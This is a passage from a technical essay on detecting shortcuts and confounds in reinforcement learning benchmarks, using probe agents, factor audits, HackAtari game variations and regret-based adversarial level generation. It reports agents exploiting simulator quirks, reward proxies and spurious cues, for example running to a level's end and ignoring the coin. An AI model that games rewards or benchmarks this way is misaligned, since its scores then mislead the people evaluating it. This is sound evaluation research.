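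The Humanoid scores also show why the floor matters. The task gives 5 points for every time step until the body falls, so a body that stands still for all 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Mania and colleagues therefore rejected earlier success thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. The linear policy in the table has a probe share of 0.91 when the floor is zero, but 0.59 when the floor is the score for standing still.

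A linear policy's success shows that the tasks are poor evidence for the value of deep networks. It does not show that walking needs no feedback, because the policy still receives every observation. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) goes further, suggesting that the tasks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning to walk. The high scores alone cannot establish that, because a linear policy might also walk well under more accurate physics.

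Rajeswaran and colleagues give more direct evidence for their explanation, which is that the standard tasks start the body in nearly the same position each time, so policies need to work only near their usual path. Their walker fell when pushed and could not get up. When they started some runs with the walker lying on the ground, the linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, but it no longer matched the larger RBF policies and a neural network, which walked better.

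### Text games with scrambled text

Text adventure games describe a scene in words and accept typed commands such as "open trap door". Researchers use them to test whether agents understand language. In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) converted each description and command into a number, then used that number to generate a fixed list of random values, which the agent received in place of the text. The same text always produced the same values, but changing one word produced unrelated ones, so the agent could recognize text it had seen before but not interpret it.

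They trained this agent and an ordinary one on 12 games from the Jericho collection, with three runs per game. The agent with scrambled text had a higher final score on five games, the same on six and a lower one only on Zork I (35.5 against 39.4). On average it reached 25% of the maximum score, compared with 21% for the ordinary agent.

Another probe received only the name of the current location, with the commands left readable. It averaged 12%, although its best single scores were often close to the ordinary agent's. An agent therefore has to tell situations apart to repeat a good run, but it doesn't need the meanings of the words.

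Two features of the set-up made this possible. The agents trained and tested on the same game, so they could memorize which command worked where. They also received a list of valid commands at each step, which shortened the search and revealed information. If "unlock box" is on the list, there is a locked box nearby. The list of available actions in SMAC leaks information in the same way. Varying the games' random seeds did not remove the effect. In a check with one run per game, the ordinary agent and the one with scrambled text both averaged about 17%.

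The experiment shows that the scores of the time were no evidence that agents understood the text. It does not show that an agent could finish the games without understanding the text, because these agents were all weak. A score of 39 on Zork I is far below the maximum of 350.

The meaning of the text did help when agents moved to a new game. Yao and colleagues trained a third agent on Zork I that also had to predict which command had led from one description to the next. They kept what it had learned about the text and retrained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. It scored about 1 point, compared with about 0.3 for the scrambled-text agent after the same transfer. Agents trained from scratch on Zork III for 100,000 steps reached at most 0.4.

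### How far ahead an agent has to plan

Other probes use a simpler learning method instead of hiding an input. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened many of the games so that they could list every reachable state and calculate exactly which actions were best.

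They then considered a crude rule that chooses the action with the highest average return if the agent plays at random after taking it. This rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, and these were largely the same environments where the standard algorithm PPO succeeded within five million steps.

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| The crude rule is optimal | 80 | 24 |
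| The crude rule is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the rule into a learning algorithm called GORP. At each step it tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each one with m runs of random play, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, it has to make T decisions. Each decision needs Aᵏ × m episodes of T steps, so the total is

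T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide.

H is about equal to the episode's length if only one exact sequence of actions earns any points. If every correct action adds a point, H is small, even if the game awards all the points at the end, because a correct first action still raises the average score of random play. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

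GORP needed fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments. On seven full-length Atari games, it beat both PPO and DQN on two and at least one of them on another three. High scores on such games are therefore weak evidence of long-range planning or clever exploration, though they may still be good evidence of other abilities. GORP produces a list of actions for one deterministic level, so its results do not apply to Procgen's main purpose, which is to test agents on new levels. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to games with randomness.

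A later benchmark shows that small, deterministic games can be hard. *The Effective Horizon Challenge*, by Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues, collected 43 environments with long effective horizons but short episodes and few states. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of them and DQN in 12. In the earlier set of 155 environments, PPO had solved 95 and DQN 117.

### Do memory benchmarks reward memory?

An environment is partially observable if the agent's current observation leaves out information it needs. Researchers often make the MuJoCo tasks partially observable by hiding positions or velocities, and assume that a better score then means better memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, using 30 training runs per agent. In most of the tasks, agents that had memory but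 couldn't see the hidden information did better than memoryless agents that saw everything.

Memory adds no information to the full state, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as the type of network. Widening the network also improved results on a walking task with hidden positions, and changing the number of parallel simulations altered results in a maze.

Tao and colleagues call an environment memory-improvable if an agent does better when it receives more of the state, all else being equal. This can be tested in Battleship by comparing three agents. The first learns only whether its last shot hit, the second sees a grid of all its past shots, and the third also sees the ships. With a good memory, the first should be able to match the second. It may never reach the upper limit set by the third, because memory can't reveal ships it hasn't found.

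Their benchmark, POBAX, contains only environments with such a gap, and three algorithms with memory all scored within it. But a gap is easy to create. The researchers produced one in the survival game Crafter by hiding the player's inventory. The gap shows that the hidden information is useful, but only a test of an agent with memory can show how much of that information past observations can replace.

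A comparison of scores can also hide differences between memory systems. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built games in pairs, one version with everything visible and one with something hidden. They measured two quantities:

- The observability gap is how much worse an agent with memory does when information is hidden.
- The memory bias is how much an agent's score changes when it gains a memory in the fully visible game, where it doesn't need one.

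From these definitions it follows that

score with hidden information = memoryless score in the visible game + memory bias − observability gap.

Two memory systems, GDN and MinGRU, had almost the same average score when information was hidden, 0.469 and 0.471. GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller, so it was better at recovering the hidden information, but its bias was 0.091 worse, which cancelled the advantage. Similarly, a memoryless probe may match an agent with memory on a task that rewards remembering, because the agent's memory made it harder to train.

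Some newer benchmarks include a memoryless probe from the start. *RMBench* (2026), a set of nine robot tasks, reports that policies without explicit memory do poorly throughout. A low score could also mean the movements are difficult, so it helps to look at how the policy fails. In *RoboMemArena* (2026), a robot has to check every drawer before putting butter in an empty one. After it closes the first drawer, the scene looks much as it did at the start, and the memoryless policy π0.5 opens the same drawer again and again, as one would expect if the task requires memory.

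### From a probe's success to a trained agent

A successful probe shows that a shortcut exists, but an ordinary agent may not use it, just as DQN hardly relied on the determinism that the Brute exploited. To find out whether a trained agent uses a shortcut, researchers have to change the agent's input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that judge where an agent's run went wrong. It moves a suspected cue in the record of a run and leaves the real error where it is. If the judge's answer moves with the cue, the cue caused the change. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes earlier work by Srikanth and Rudinger, who used altered examples to test whether models that compare two sentences use a shortcut.

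The probe's success is still reason enough for a benchmark's designers to act. Even if no current agent uses the shortcut, a later one might, and its score would look like progress.

### When a probe fails

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. The probe may have trained badly, as when one algorithm found no open-loop policy on a StarCraft map and another then did. The confound may also depend on a combination of inputs that no single probe receives.

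Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an example of this from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. The researchers added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the pair of code words gave away the answer.

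| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each answer once, so a probe given only one of the code words gains no information about the answer from it. Both standard probes would therefore miss the confound, even though a model given both code words can get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

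The original SNLI contains a milder version of the problem. A model given only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time, and one given the full input was right 88.3% of the time. When Feng and colleagues added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose to 74.6%. This gain equals 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong, which researchers had treated as the "hard" ones. For example, given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the model correctly predicted "contradiction", apparently because people in the training sentences tend to smile at cameras.

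The corridor game could have the same flaw. Suppose the generator puts the coin on the right when the floor and walls are the same colour and on the left when they differ. An agent that sees only the floor or only the walls finds the coin half the time, but one that sees both can find it every time without seeing the coin itself. A probing agent that sees everything except the coin would expose this confound.

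Standard probes would probably also have missed the confound in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right. A blind agent cannot jump over obstacles it does not see, and a fixed list of actions fails on new levels, so both would have scored poorly. But an agent trained with an invisible coin could have earned close to the full score by running to the end. Designers should therefore include a probe that hides only the goal.

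Probes won't rule out every confound. As Feng and colleagues point out, each probe tests one hypothesis about how a model might cheat, and nobody can list every such hypothesis. Designers who revise a benchmark until their probes fail may only have made it hard for those probes. SWAG, a multiple-choice language test, used wrong answers selected to fool a set of simple models, but the stronger model BERT then solved the test easily.

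### A protocol before release

Designers could run the following checks on each task before publishing a benchmark. The thresholds are judgement calls, and higher-stakes benchmarks might need stricter ones.

1. Write down the ability that the task should measure and what an agent needs in order to show it. Choose a probe for each of those needs. For a robot that follows instructions, this means at least a blind and an instruction-free probe. Add one that hides only the goal.
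2. Run the random and do-nothing agents for 500 episodes each. Use the better score as the floor R, or the score for standing still if the task pays for survival.
3. Train the full agent and the probes with the same algorithm, network size and number of steps, using three random seeds each. Test every policy for 500 episodes on held-out levels.
4. Train seven more seeds of the full agent and the probe wherever the probe share is above 0.2 or varies widely between seeds.
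5. Test the best policy of each kind on fresh levels, so that a lucky result does not decide the matter. Stop the release of the task if the whole 95% interval for the probe share lies above 0.5. For the probe that hides the goal, stop at 0.2.
6. Change the task or narrow the claim about what it measures, then repeat the checks. Publish the probe scores with the benchmark, including the low ones.

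The best seed matters more than the average because one successful policy is enough to prove that a shortcut exists. In tests with 100 seeds, Mania and colleagues' random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most walking tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. If a probe succeeds in 20% of training runs, all three seeds will miss the shortcut 51% of the time, and all ten will miss it 11% of the time. Step 4 does not catch a probe that fails on all three of its first seeds, so designers with enough compute should use ten from the start.

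The computing time needed to probe agents depends mostly on training. In *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on altered versions of the 16 Procgen games to separate the difficulty of seeing from the difficulty of learning. One run of 200 million steps took about 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), and their roughly 450 runs used over 10,000 GPU-hours.

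At that rate, training a full agent and three probes with three seeds each on 16 games would take 192 runs, or about 4,600 GPU-hours. If four games then needed seven more seeds each for the full agent and one probe, that would add 56 runs and 1,300 GPU-hours. The total, about 6,000 GPU-hours, would keep 32 GPUs busy for eight days. Linear policies take far less compute to train. On a single machine with 48 processors, Mania and colleagues' search reached a score of 6,000 on Humanoid within 21 minutes for half of its seeds.

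## Randomization checks

In a randomization check, researchers change the levels and the agent keeps all its inputs, whereas a probe agent plays the unchanged benchmark with some of its inputs missing. Sticky actions, the random armies of SMACv2 and the moved objects of LIBERO-PRO each varied something that a benchmark had held fixed, but in those cases the researchers already suspected a particular shortcut. A systematic check instead goes through everything the level generator sets.

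### The factor audit

A factor is any property of a level that the generator sets, such as its length or goal position. The audit has four steps.

1. List every factor, including those that never change. For CoinRun, the list needs not only the difficulty setting, which changes from level to level, but also two fixed rules: the character starts at the far left, and the coin lies at the far right. Fixed rules are easy to leave out because they don't look like settings.
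2. Generate several thousand levels. For each one, record every factor, the position of the goal and, if a solver can compute it, the best first action. Then measure how well each factor predicts the goal or the action. This step needs no agent.
3. Break each strong link by drawing the factor independently of the goal. Leave everything else as it was, and check that the new levels are solvable.
4. Run trained agents on the new levels without further training, and compare the results with their scores on ordinary levels.

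Step 4 is most informative when the two levels in a pair differ in a single factor. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model this way in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained the model, which could call a web search or a Python interpreter, on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. They put a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index in front of every factual question. They then tested the model on new mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Accuracy was nearly the same (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a test that recorded only final answers would have missed the shortcut.

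Putting tags that suggested programming in front of the mathematics problems had no comparable effect. During training the model had improved at factual questions but hardly at mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the agent has learned to use well. If they are right, a weak agent can pass step 4 on a benchmark that contains a confound, so designers should retest with the strongest agents they have.

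### How much one factor reveals about another

Mutual information is a convenient measure for step 2. For the coin's position C and the level's end E, it is

I(C; E) = H(C) − H(C | E),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the coin in bits and H(C | E) is the uncertainty that remains once the end is known. If n positions are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n. Suppose a level can end at any of 16 equally likely positions.

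| Where the generator puts the coin | H(C) | H(C \| E) | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the end | 4 | 0 | 4 bits |
| At any of 16 positions, whatever the end | 4 | 4 | 0 bits |
| Anywhere between the start and the end | 3.48 | 2.77 | 0.71 bits |
| Always at the end, and all levels are equally long | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

In the first row, the position of the level's end determines the coin's position exactly. In the second row, the two positions are fully independent, which is possible only if every level extends past all 16 coin positions. The third row shows the more natural way to move a coin, but the two positions still share some information because a coin can be in the sixteenth position only in the longest levels.

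The last row is the worst case, even though it has zero bits of mutual information. The coin never moves, so there is no uncertainty for any factor to reduce, and an agent can score perfectly by running to the end. Designers should therefore check H(C) first and randomize the goal if it is zero, whatever the mutual information.

Small samples also make unrelated factors look related. For two independent factors with 16 values each, the estimated mutual information is too high by about 15 × 15 / (2N ln 2) bits on average, where N is the number of levels. That is 0.16 bits for 1,000 levels and 0.016 for 10,000. Generating levels usually takes little compute compared with training, so there is little reason to use a small sample.

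### How many levels a test needs

If a fraction q of levels separates two policies, the probability that n random test levels include no separating level is (1 − q)ⁿ. In the corridor example, this is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A tester needs roughly 3/q levels for a 95% chance of including at least one separating level, which is about 3,000 when q is 0.001. A designer who inspects 10,000 random levels and finds no separating level can be 95% confident that q is below 0.03%.

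A test can include separating levels without anyone noticing. Cobbe and colleagues averaged each CoinRun score over 10,000 episodes, so even 200 separating levels would have lowered the runner's average by at most two percentage points. A reader could easily have attributed such a small drop to difficult obstacles.

Step 3 avoids the problem by making every altered level a separating level. If an agent succeeds on 98% of ordinary levels and 60% of altered ones, 50 levels of each kind are enough to detect the difference, which is about five times its standard error.

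### Why held-out seeds are a different test

Testing on held-out seeds, the standard safeguard in procedurally generated benchmarks, detects memorization. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) describes an extreme case in which a policy recognizes each level from its first observation and replays the actions it memorized for that level. Such a policy has no memorized actions for a level generated from a new seed.

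A new seed draws another level from the same generator. In the example with 16 level ends, there are 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of coin position and level end, but a generator that always puts the coin at the end produces only 16 of them. Levels from held-out seeds have those same 16 combinations, while a randomization check tests the other 240.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish generators that accept only a seed from controllable ones, in which researchers can set individual factors. With a seed-only generator, the only real choice is how many levels to use for training. Testing on held-out seeds after training on all the others then checks for little more than memorization. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues still think this should be the standard protocol in reinforcement learning, because the older practice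 was to test agents on their training levels.

In a controllable environment, researchers can also link factors in training and separate them in the test. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which either friction or gravity can depart from its normal value during training, but never both at once. A test level with low friction and low gravity then combines values that the agent has met only separately. They expect agents to find this harder than if the factors had varied together in training. An accidental confound also leaves combinations out of training, but nobody has planned a test that includes them.

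### Changing Atari games through their memory

Atari games have no generator to audit, and their source code is proprietary. Blüml and colleagues instead changed the games while they ran by overwriting values in the console's memory. The first version of their tool, which *HackAtari* (2024) introduced, had 50 variations on 16 games. The 2025 version has more than 224 variations on more than 33 games, including the motionless Pong opponent. Some of the others are:

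- In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, all the cars stand still.
- In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks that the player jumps on are lined up and don't move.
- In Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts that can kill the player are gone.
- In Space Invaders, the protective shields are one or three pixels further to the right.

Earlier tests often made games harder, so a drop in score could simply mean that the agent was not skilled enough. Blüml and colleagues therefore focused on simplifications, which they define as variations on which people do at least as well as on the original game.

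The tests covered image-based agents, including DQN, C51, PPO and IMPALA. They also covered several object-based agents, including the concept-bottleneck agents from the Pong experiments, a neural network that receives a list of objects, and OCCAM, which hides the background. All had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. The main comparison covered 17 games with one to four variations each, and each agent played 30 episodes per game.

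To combine scores from games with different scales, the researchers expressed each score relative to random play and a human expert's score. They then averaged the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games could not dominate the average.

Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations. The concept-bottleneck agents lost the least, about 20% overall. IMPALA's average also fell but stayed above the human experts' level. It may still have used shortcuts, because an agent that starts far above the human level can lose a lot and remain above it. Differences between the other learning algorithms mattered less than the type of network or the use of objects.

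#### The study with 128 people

To test whether the variations were harder than the original games, Blüml and colleagues ran an online study with 128 people, aged 18 to 73. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, was tested on it for another 15 minutes, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. The researchers chose not to select professional gamers, who might do well at any game without adapting. People maintained their scores far better than the agents did.

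The order of play weakens this comparison. Everyone played the variation last, after almost half an hour with the original, so practice may have hidden a small increase in difficulty. The agents got no such practice on the variation. Only eight or nine people played each game, enough to detect a collapse like the agents' but not a modest decline. Because the researchers chose variations on which most agents had done worse, the study cannot show how often agents fail on simplifications in general.

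### What a drop on an easier game proves

The argument behind HackAtari is that a player with the intended skill should do at least as well when the game gets easier. If an agent does worse, a lack of skill can't be the explanation, because the easier game demands less skill, so the agent must have learned something else. This reasoning rules out the intended policy only if the variation is easier for every player with the intended skill and the score still measures that skill, and each condition sometimes fails.

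A lower score on a modified game does not always show that an agent learned the wrong behavior. In Kangaroo, players earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys makes the game safer but also removes a source of points, as does removing the enemies from Seaquest. An agent that relied on punching monkeys will score less, even though it was doing exactly what the reward encouraged. Any fault here is in the reward. Comparing scores with those of human experts does not correct for the lost points, because the expert scores come from the original games.

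The first condition depends on what a player already knows. People know they can walk past parked cars, but an agent that has only seen moving cars does not, so a road of stopped cars may be easy for people and unfamiliar to the agent. The agent's drop in performance then shows a real difference between people and agents, but it does not identify a shortcut. Space Invaders has a similar problem. If an agent plays worse because the shields have moved by one pixel, it evidently relies on details of the picture, but there is no obvious cue like the opponent's paddle.

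Two controls would strengthen the inference. The first is to make a change that looks equally strange but leaves the suspected cue intact. If an agent can play Pong with a recoloured opponent but not with a motionless one, unfamiliarity alone is a poor explanation for the failure. The second is to train a new agent on the variation. If it learns the altered game as quickly and as well as the first agent learned the original, the variation is no harder for that kind of learner, regardless of how hard people find it.

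The second control is now much faster to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. A PPO agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour from images, or in under 17 minutes from lists of objects. The rewritten code also allows changes that memory edits cannot make. In Kangaroo, for example, the positions of the ladders are not stored in the console's memory, so HackAtari could remove monkeys but not move ladders.

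PPO agents tested on 15 of the rewritten games generally scored lower on the modified versions and rarely scored higher. The rewritten games are meant to pose the same learning problems as the originals but are not exact copies, so a shortcut could exist in one and not the other. However, Delfosse and colleagues report that agents found the same shortcuts in the original and rewritten versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

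### Changing only what the agent sees

Another kind of test leaves the rules of a task alone and changes only the observations. Song and colleagues, who studied the timer in Sonic, also built artificial tasks of this kind. In the simplest, an agent controls a system with state s and observes

o = (W s, W_θ s),

where W is a fixed matrix and W_θ is a random matrix that differs from level to level. Both parts of the observation contain the whole state, so on a single level the agent can act perfectly using either part or any mixture of the two. On a new level, only the first part still means the same thing.

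The first part had 100 numbers and the second had 1,000. The performance gap between training levels and new levels grew roughly with the square root of the size of the second part. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent cannot remove the agent's reliance on the second part. Adding layers to the policy narrowed the gap, even though they did not let the policy compute anything new.

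In another test, image-based networks received only the misleading part, so they could succeed only by memorizing. The plain network that DQN uses could memorize 30 levels of one task but not 50. The IMPALA network could memorize two levels but not five, and a larger version could not memorize two. This may partly explain why IMPALA held up better in HackAtari, where it was the only image-based agent with a different network, but nobody has tested the connection.

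W_θ changes with every level, so testing on held-out levels exposes an agent that relies on it. A cue that imitates CoinRun's coin has to work on every training level and fail only in the test. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a tool that adds such cues to an environment, as features that indicate the best action during training and turn into noise at test time. Designers could use these cues to check the audit itself, since an audit that misses a planted shortcut will probably miss others.

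Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the black backgrounds of Atari games with videos of moving cars. Scores fell sharply in many games. In Amidar, random noise in the background made little difference to two of the algorithms, but video reduced their scores drastically. Because these agents trained with the altered backgrounds, the results show that the games became harder to learn, not that agents trained on ordinary Atari rely on the background.

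The same paper reports a more revealing test on four MuJoCo walking tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the whole camera image with random noise, PPO and A2C learned policies as good as those they had learned from real images. The researchers concluded that the algorithms were solving the tasks open-loop and that MuJoCo may be a weak benchmark. The first conclusion is well supported for these agents, but the second is less certain. As the researchers suspected, the agents trained on real images may have settled for poor policies that ignored the picture, in which case the result is little evidence of what the tasks require.

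### Opening up Procgen's generator

Procgen, the suite of 16 games that includes the later version of CoinRun, originally let researchers choose a level number and a difficulty, easy or hard. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) found in *C-Procgen* that some easy levels were harder than some hard ones. They rewrote the code to expose more than 200 parameters, such as the agent's speed, the size of the map, the number of sections and the rewards.

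One command reads the parameters of the current level for step 2 of the audit, and another sets them before the next episode for step 3. Each time step takes only about 11% longer, and reading or setting the parameters takes less time than a single step of the original game.

Tan and colleagues supply no standard tests with the parameters, and they warn that so many settings could overwhelm users and make studies hard to compare. A list of parameters may also be incomplete, since a program can contain a rule, such as "put the coin in the last section", that isn't a number anyone can set. Kirk and colleagues recommend designing the generator from the start so that the researcher sets the factors that matter and the generator randomizes the rest.

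### Solvable levels and changes in difficulty

Randomization can produce levels that no agent can solve, such as one with the coin inside a wall. Langosco and colleagues avoided this in CoinRun by moving the coin only to reachable places. A subtler failure is when each level is solvable but no single policy can solve them all. If the goal's position varies and nothing in the observation indicates where it is, even a perfect agent has to guess. Kirk and colleagues cite Irpan and Song for the requirement that one policy be able to do well on all the levels.

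Moving the coin can also change a level's difficulty. A coin in the middle of a level is closer to the start, with fewer obstacles on the way, so an agent might score better on the altered levels even if it sometimes misses the coin. Training a reference agent on the randomized levels helps separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of what the original agent learned. Suppose the original agent falls from 98% to 60% when the coin moves, and the reference agent reaches 95% on the same altered levels. Then at most about 3 of the 38 points lost come from difficulty, and the rest come from what the original agent learned.

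### Too many combinations

C-Procgen has an average of more than 12 parameters per game. Twelve factors with two values each give 4,096 combinations, and with ten values each they give a trillion. Designers don't need to test them all. If each level sets every two-valued factor randomly and independently, 1,000 levels provide about 500 examples of each value and about 250 of each combination of values for any two factors. That is enough to find a confound that depends on two factors, like the matching floor and wall colours described earlier.

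Randomization checks can still miss confounds that depend on many factors at once. Testing many factors also produces false alarms. With 12 harmless factors and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 46% chance that at least one looks suspicious, so a surprising result needs a second test on new levels.

### Does a fair test have to stay within the training distribution?

One can object that an agent should be tested only on the kind of levels it trained on. If every coin in training lay at the end of the level, running to the end solved the task, and moving the coin afterwards changes it. Kirk and colleagues partly support this objection. When a factor goes beyond its training range, they see "no reason to expect a policy to generalise correctly to entirely unseen values" without prior knowledge or other help.

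The objection weakens conclusions about agents, including the claim in the title of Blüml and colleagues' paper that such agents are not even close to human intelligence, because an agent trained from scratch on one version of a game never had a chance to learn which details could change. It weakens conclusions about a benchmark much less. If CoinRun is supposed to measure whether agents can find a coin, a score that an agent could equally well get while ignoring the coin is inadequate, however reasonable the agent's behaviour was.

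Randomizing the coin's position also answers the objection, because agents can then train and test on the same distribution and their score will depend on finding the coin. A small share of such levels in training considerably changed the CoinRun agents' behaviour, though the test needs a larger share for the difference to show in the average score. Designers need levels from outside the training distribution only to diagnose agents that have already been trained.

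### Factors that nobody listed

The audit can vary only the factors that someone thought to list. In Pong, a list might have included the speed of the ball and the size of the paddles, but probably not the rule that moves the opponent. *Bad Genius* (2026), which studies the software built around language models to turn them into agents, similarly argues that shortcuts in its own benchmarks can arise from many parts of the test procedure and escape both human inspection and fixed automatic rules. It uses a coding agent to look for changes to the benchmark that would expose a shortcut, and repeats the search each time the software improves.

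Sometimes designers identify a possible confound but cannot vary it. For example, a collection of recorded drives contains only what happened on the road, so they cannot produce the same scene with a different driver. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their training method, which cannot help if none of the levels available before deployment distinguishes the true goal from the proxy. They also assume that the reward is correct on the levels that do. If designers randomize the coin's position but their code still gives the reward at the end of the level, an agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end will be rewarded as before.

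## Adversarial level generation

A randomization check alters levels at random, after somebody has chosen which factors to alter. In adversarial level generation, a second program instead searches for levels by proposing them, running the agent on them and keeping those on which the agent does badly but a good agent would not. Researchers developed most of these methods to choose training levels, but a tester can also use them to find levels that a finished agent handles badly.

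### Regret

Regret is the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the score the agent gets there. For a policy π on a level θ,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. A simpler search would look for levels where V(π; θ) is low, but the corridor game shows why this goes wrong.

| Corridor | Best possible score | Runner's score | Runner's regret |
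|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin at the left end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin walled off from the agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The runner scores 0 in both the second and third corridors, so a search for low scores can't distinguish them. It may return only levels with walled-off coins, which reveal nothing about the runner. Regret does distinguish the two corridors, because it is high only in the second.

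In one of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, about 18% of ordinary levels were unsolvable because walls cut off the goal. When they searched for levels with low scores, unsolvable levels made up around 80% of the collection in most of their runs. Agents trained on that collection failed even on ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) reports the same problem with the MuJoCo hopper, where the search chose forces to apply to the joints. Once those forces could match the hopper's own strength, the low-score search drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training.

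If a solver can confirm that a level is solvable, and every solvable level has a maximum score of 1, then regret is 1 minus the agent's score. In most environments, though, nobody can compute the maximum score for each level, so the search has to use an estimate.

### Three ways to search for regret

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED, which estimates the best possible score with a second agent.

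1. A level designer, itself a learning program, builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The tested agent and the second agent each play the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the tested agent's average return.
4. The designer and the second agent learn to increase this number, while the tested agent learns to reduce it.

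In an unsolvable maze both agents score zero, so the designer gets no reward for building one. Dennis and colleagues prove that the tested agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret if the three programs reach an equilibrium where none can do better by changing alone, and the designer and the second agent can't do better by changing together. Training isn't guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. Still, PAIRED agents solved 40% and 18% of trials in the two hardest hand-made mazes, while agents trained on random mazes solved none.

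The estimate reveals a failure only if the second agent avoids it. If both agents always run right in the corridor, both score 0 when the coin is on the left, and the estimated regret is 0. Luck can also inflate the estimate, because it compares the second agent's best run with the first agent's average. If a level gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, and each agent plays it four times, the second agent's best run scores 1 with probability 15/16. The estimate then averages 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although the true regret is 0.

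*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced a method of the same name that needs only a generator that can reproduce a level from its seed. It has no level designer.

1. Before each run, the program chooses at random between a new level and one it has played before.
2. After the run, it scores the level by the average size of the critic's prediction errors, meaning how far the rewards departed from what the critic expected.
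3. It ranks the levels by score and replays high-ranking ones more often. With the simplest setting, the level in rank r gets a weight of 1/r, so three levels would have chances of 55%, 27% and 18%.
4. It also gives some preference to levels it has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date.

An agent that expects to fail and does fail makes no prediction error, even if its regret is high. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaced the prediction-error score with one of two estimates of regret. The first, positive value loss, counts only the errors where the outcome was better than predicted. The second, maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return any run has achieved on that level. The paper also stopped training the agent on new levels, using them only to find candidates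 for replay. With these changes, the agent's policy at equilibrium again has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

The same paper compared the methods on a car-racing game. PAIRED's designer came to generate simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent, and the tested agent drove badly even on those. Replaying random tracks with high estimated regret worked much better, so a learned designer does not necessarily find better levels than random sampling with a good filter.

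However, random sampling rarely produces complicated levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with ACCEL, which edits levels where the agent already has high regret.

1. ACCEL starts from simple levels, such as empty rooms, and keeps those with high estimated regret.
2. It trains the agent on a level from this collection.
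3. It makes a few random changes to the level, such as adding a wall or moving the goal.
4. It runs the agent on the edited level without training, and adds the level to the collection if its estimated regret is high.

ACCEL agents solved nearly all of a set of unfamiliar mazes, while agents trained with the 2021 version of level replay solved under 80%.

ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, which is only partly true of the corridor. If the coin can lie in any cell, the runner's regret is 0 when the coin is to the right of the start and 1 when it is to the left. Moving the coin from the far right towards the start therefore doesn't increase regret, so regret can't guide the search towards the left side. But once an edit happens to put the coin there, further edits to the walls or colours quickly produce many more levels with the coin on the left.

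### What the estimates miss

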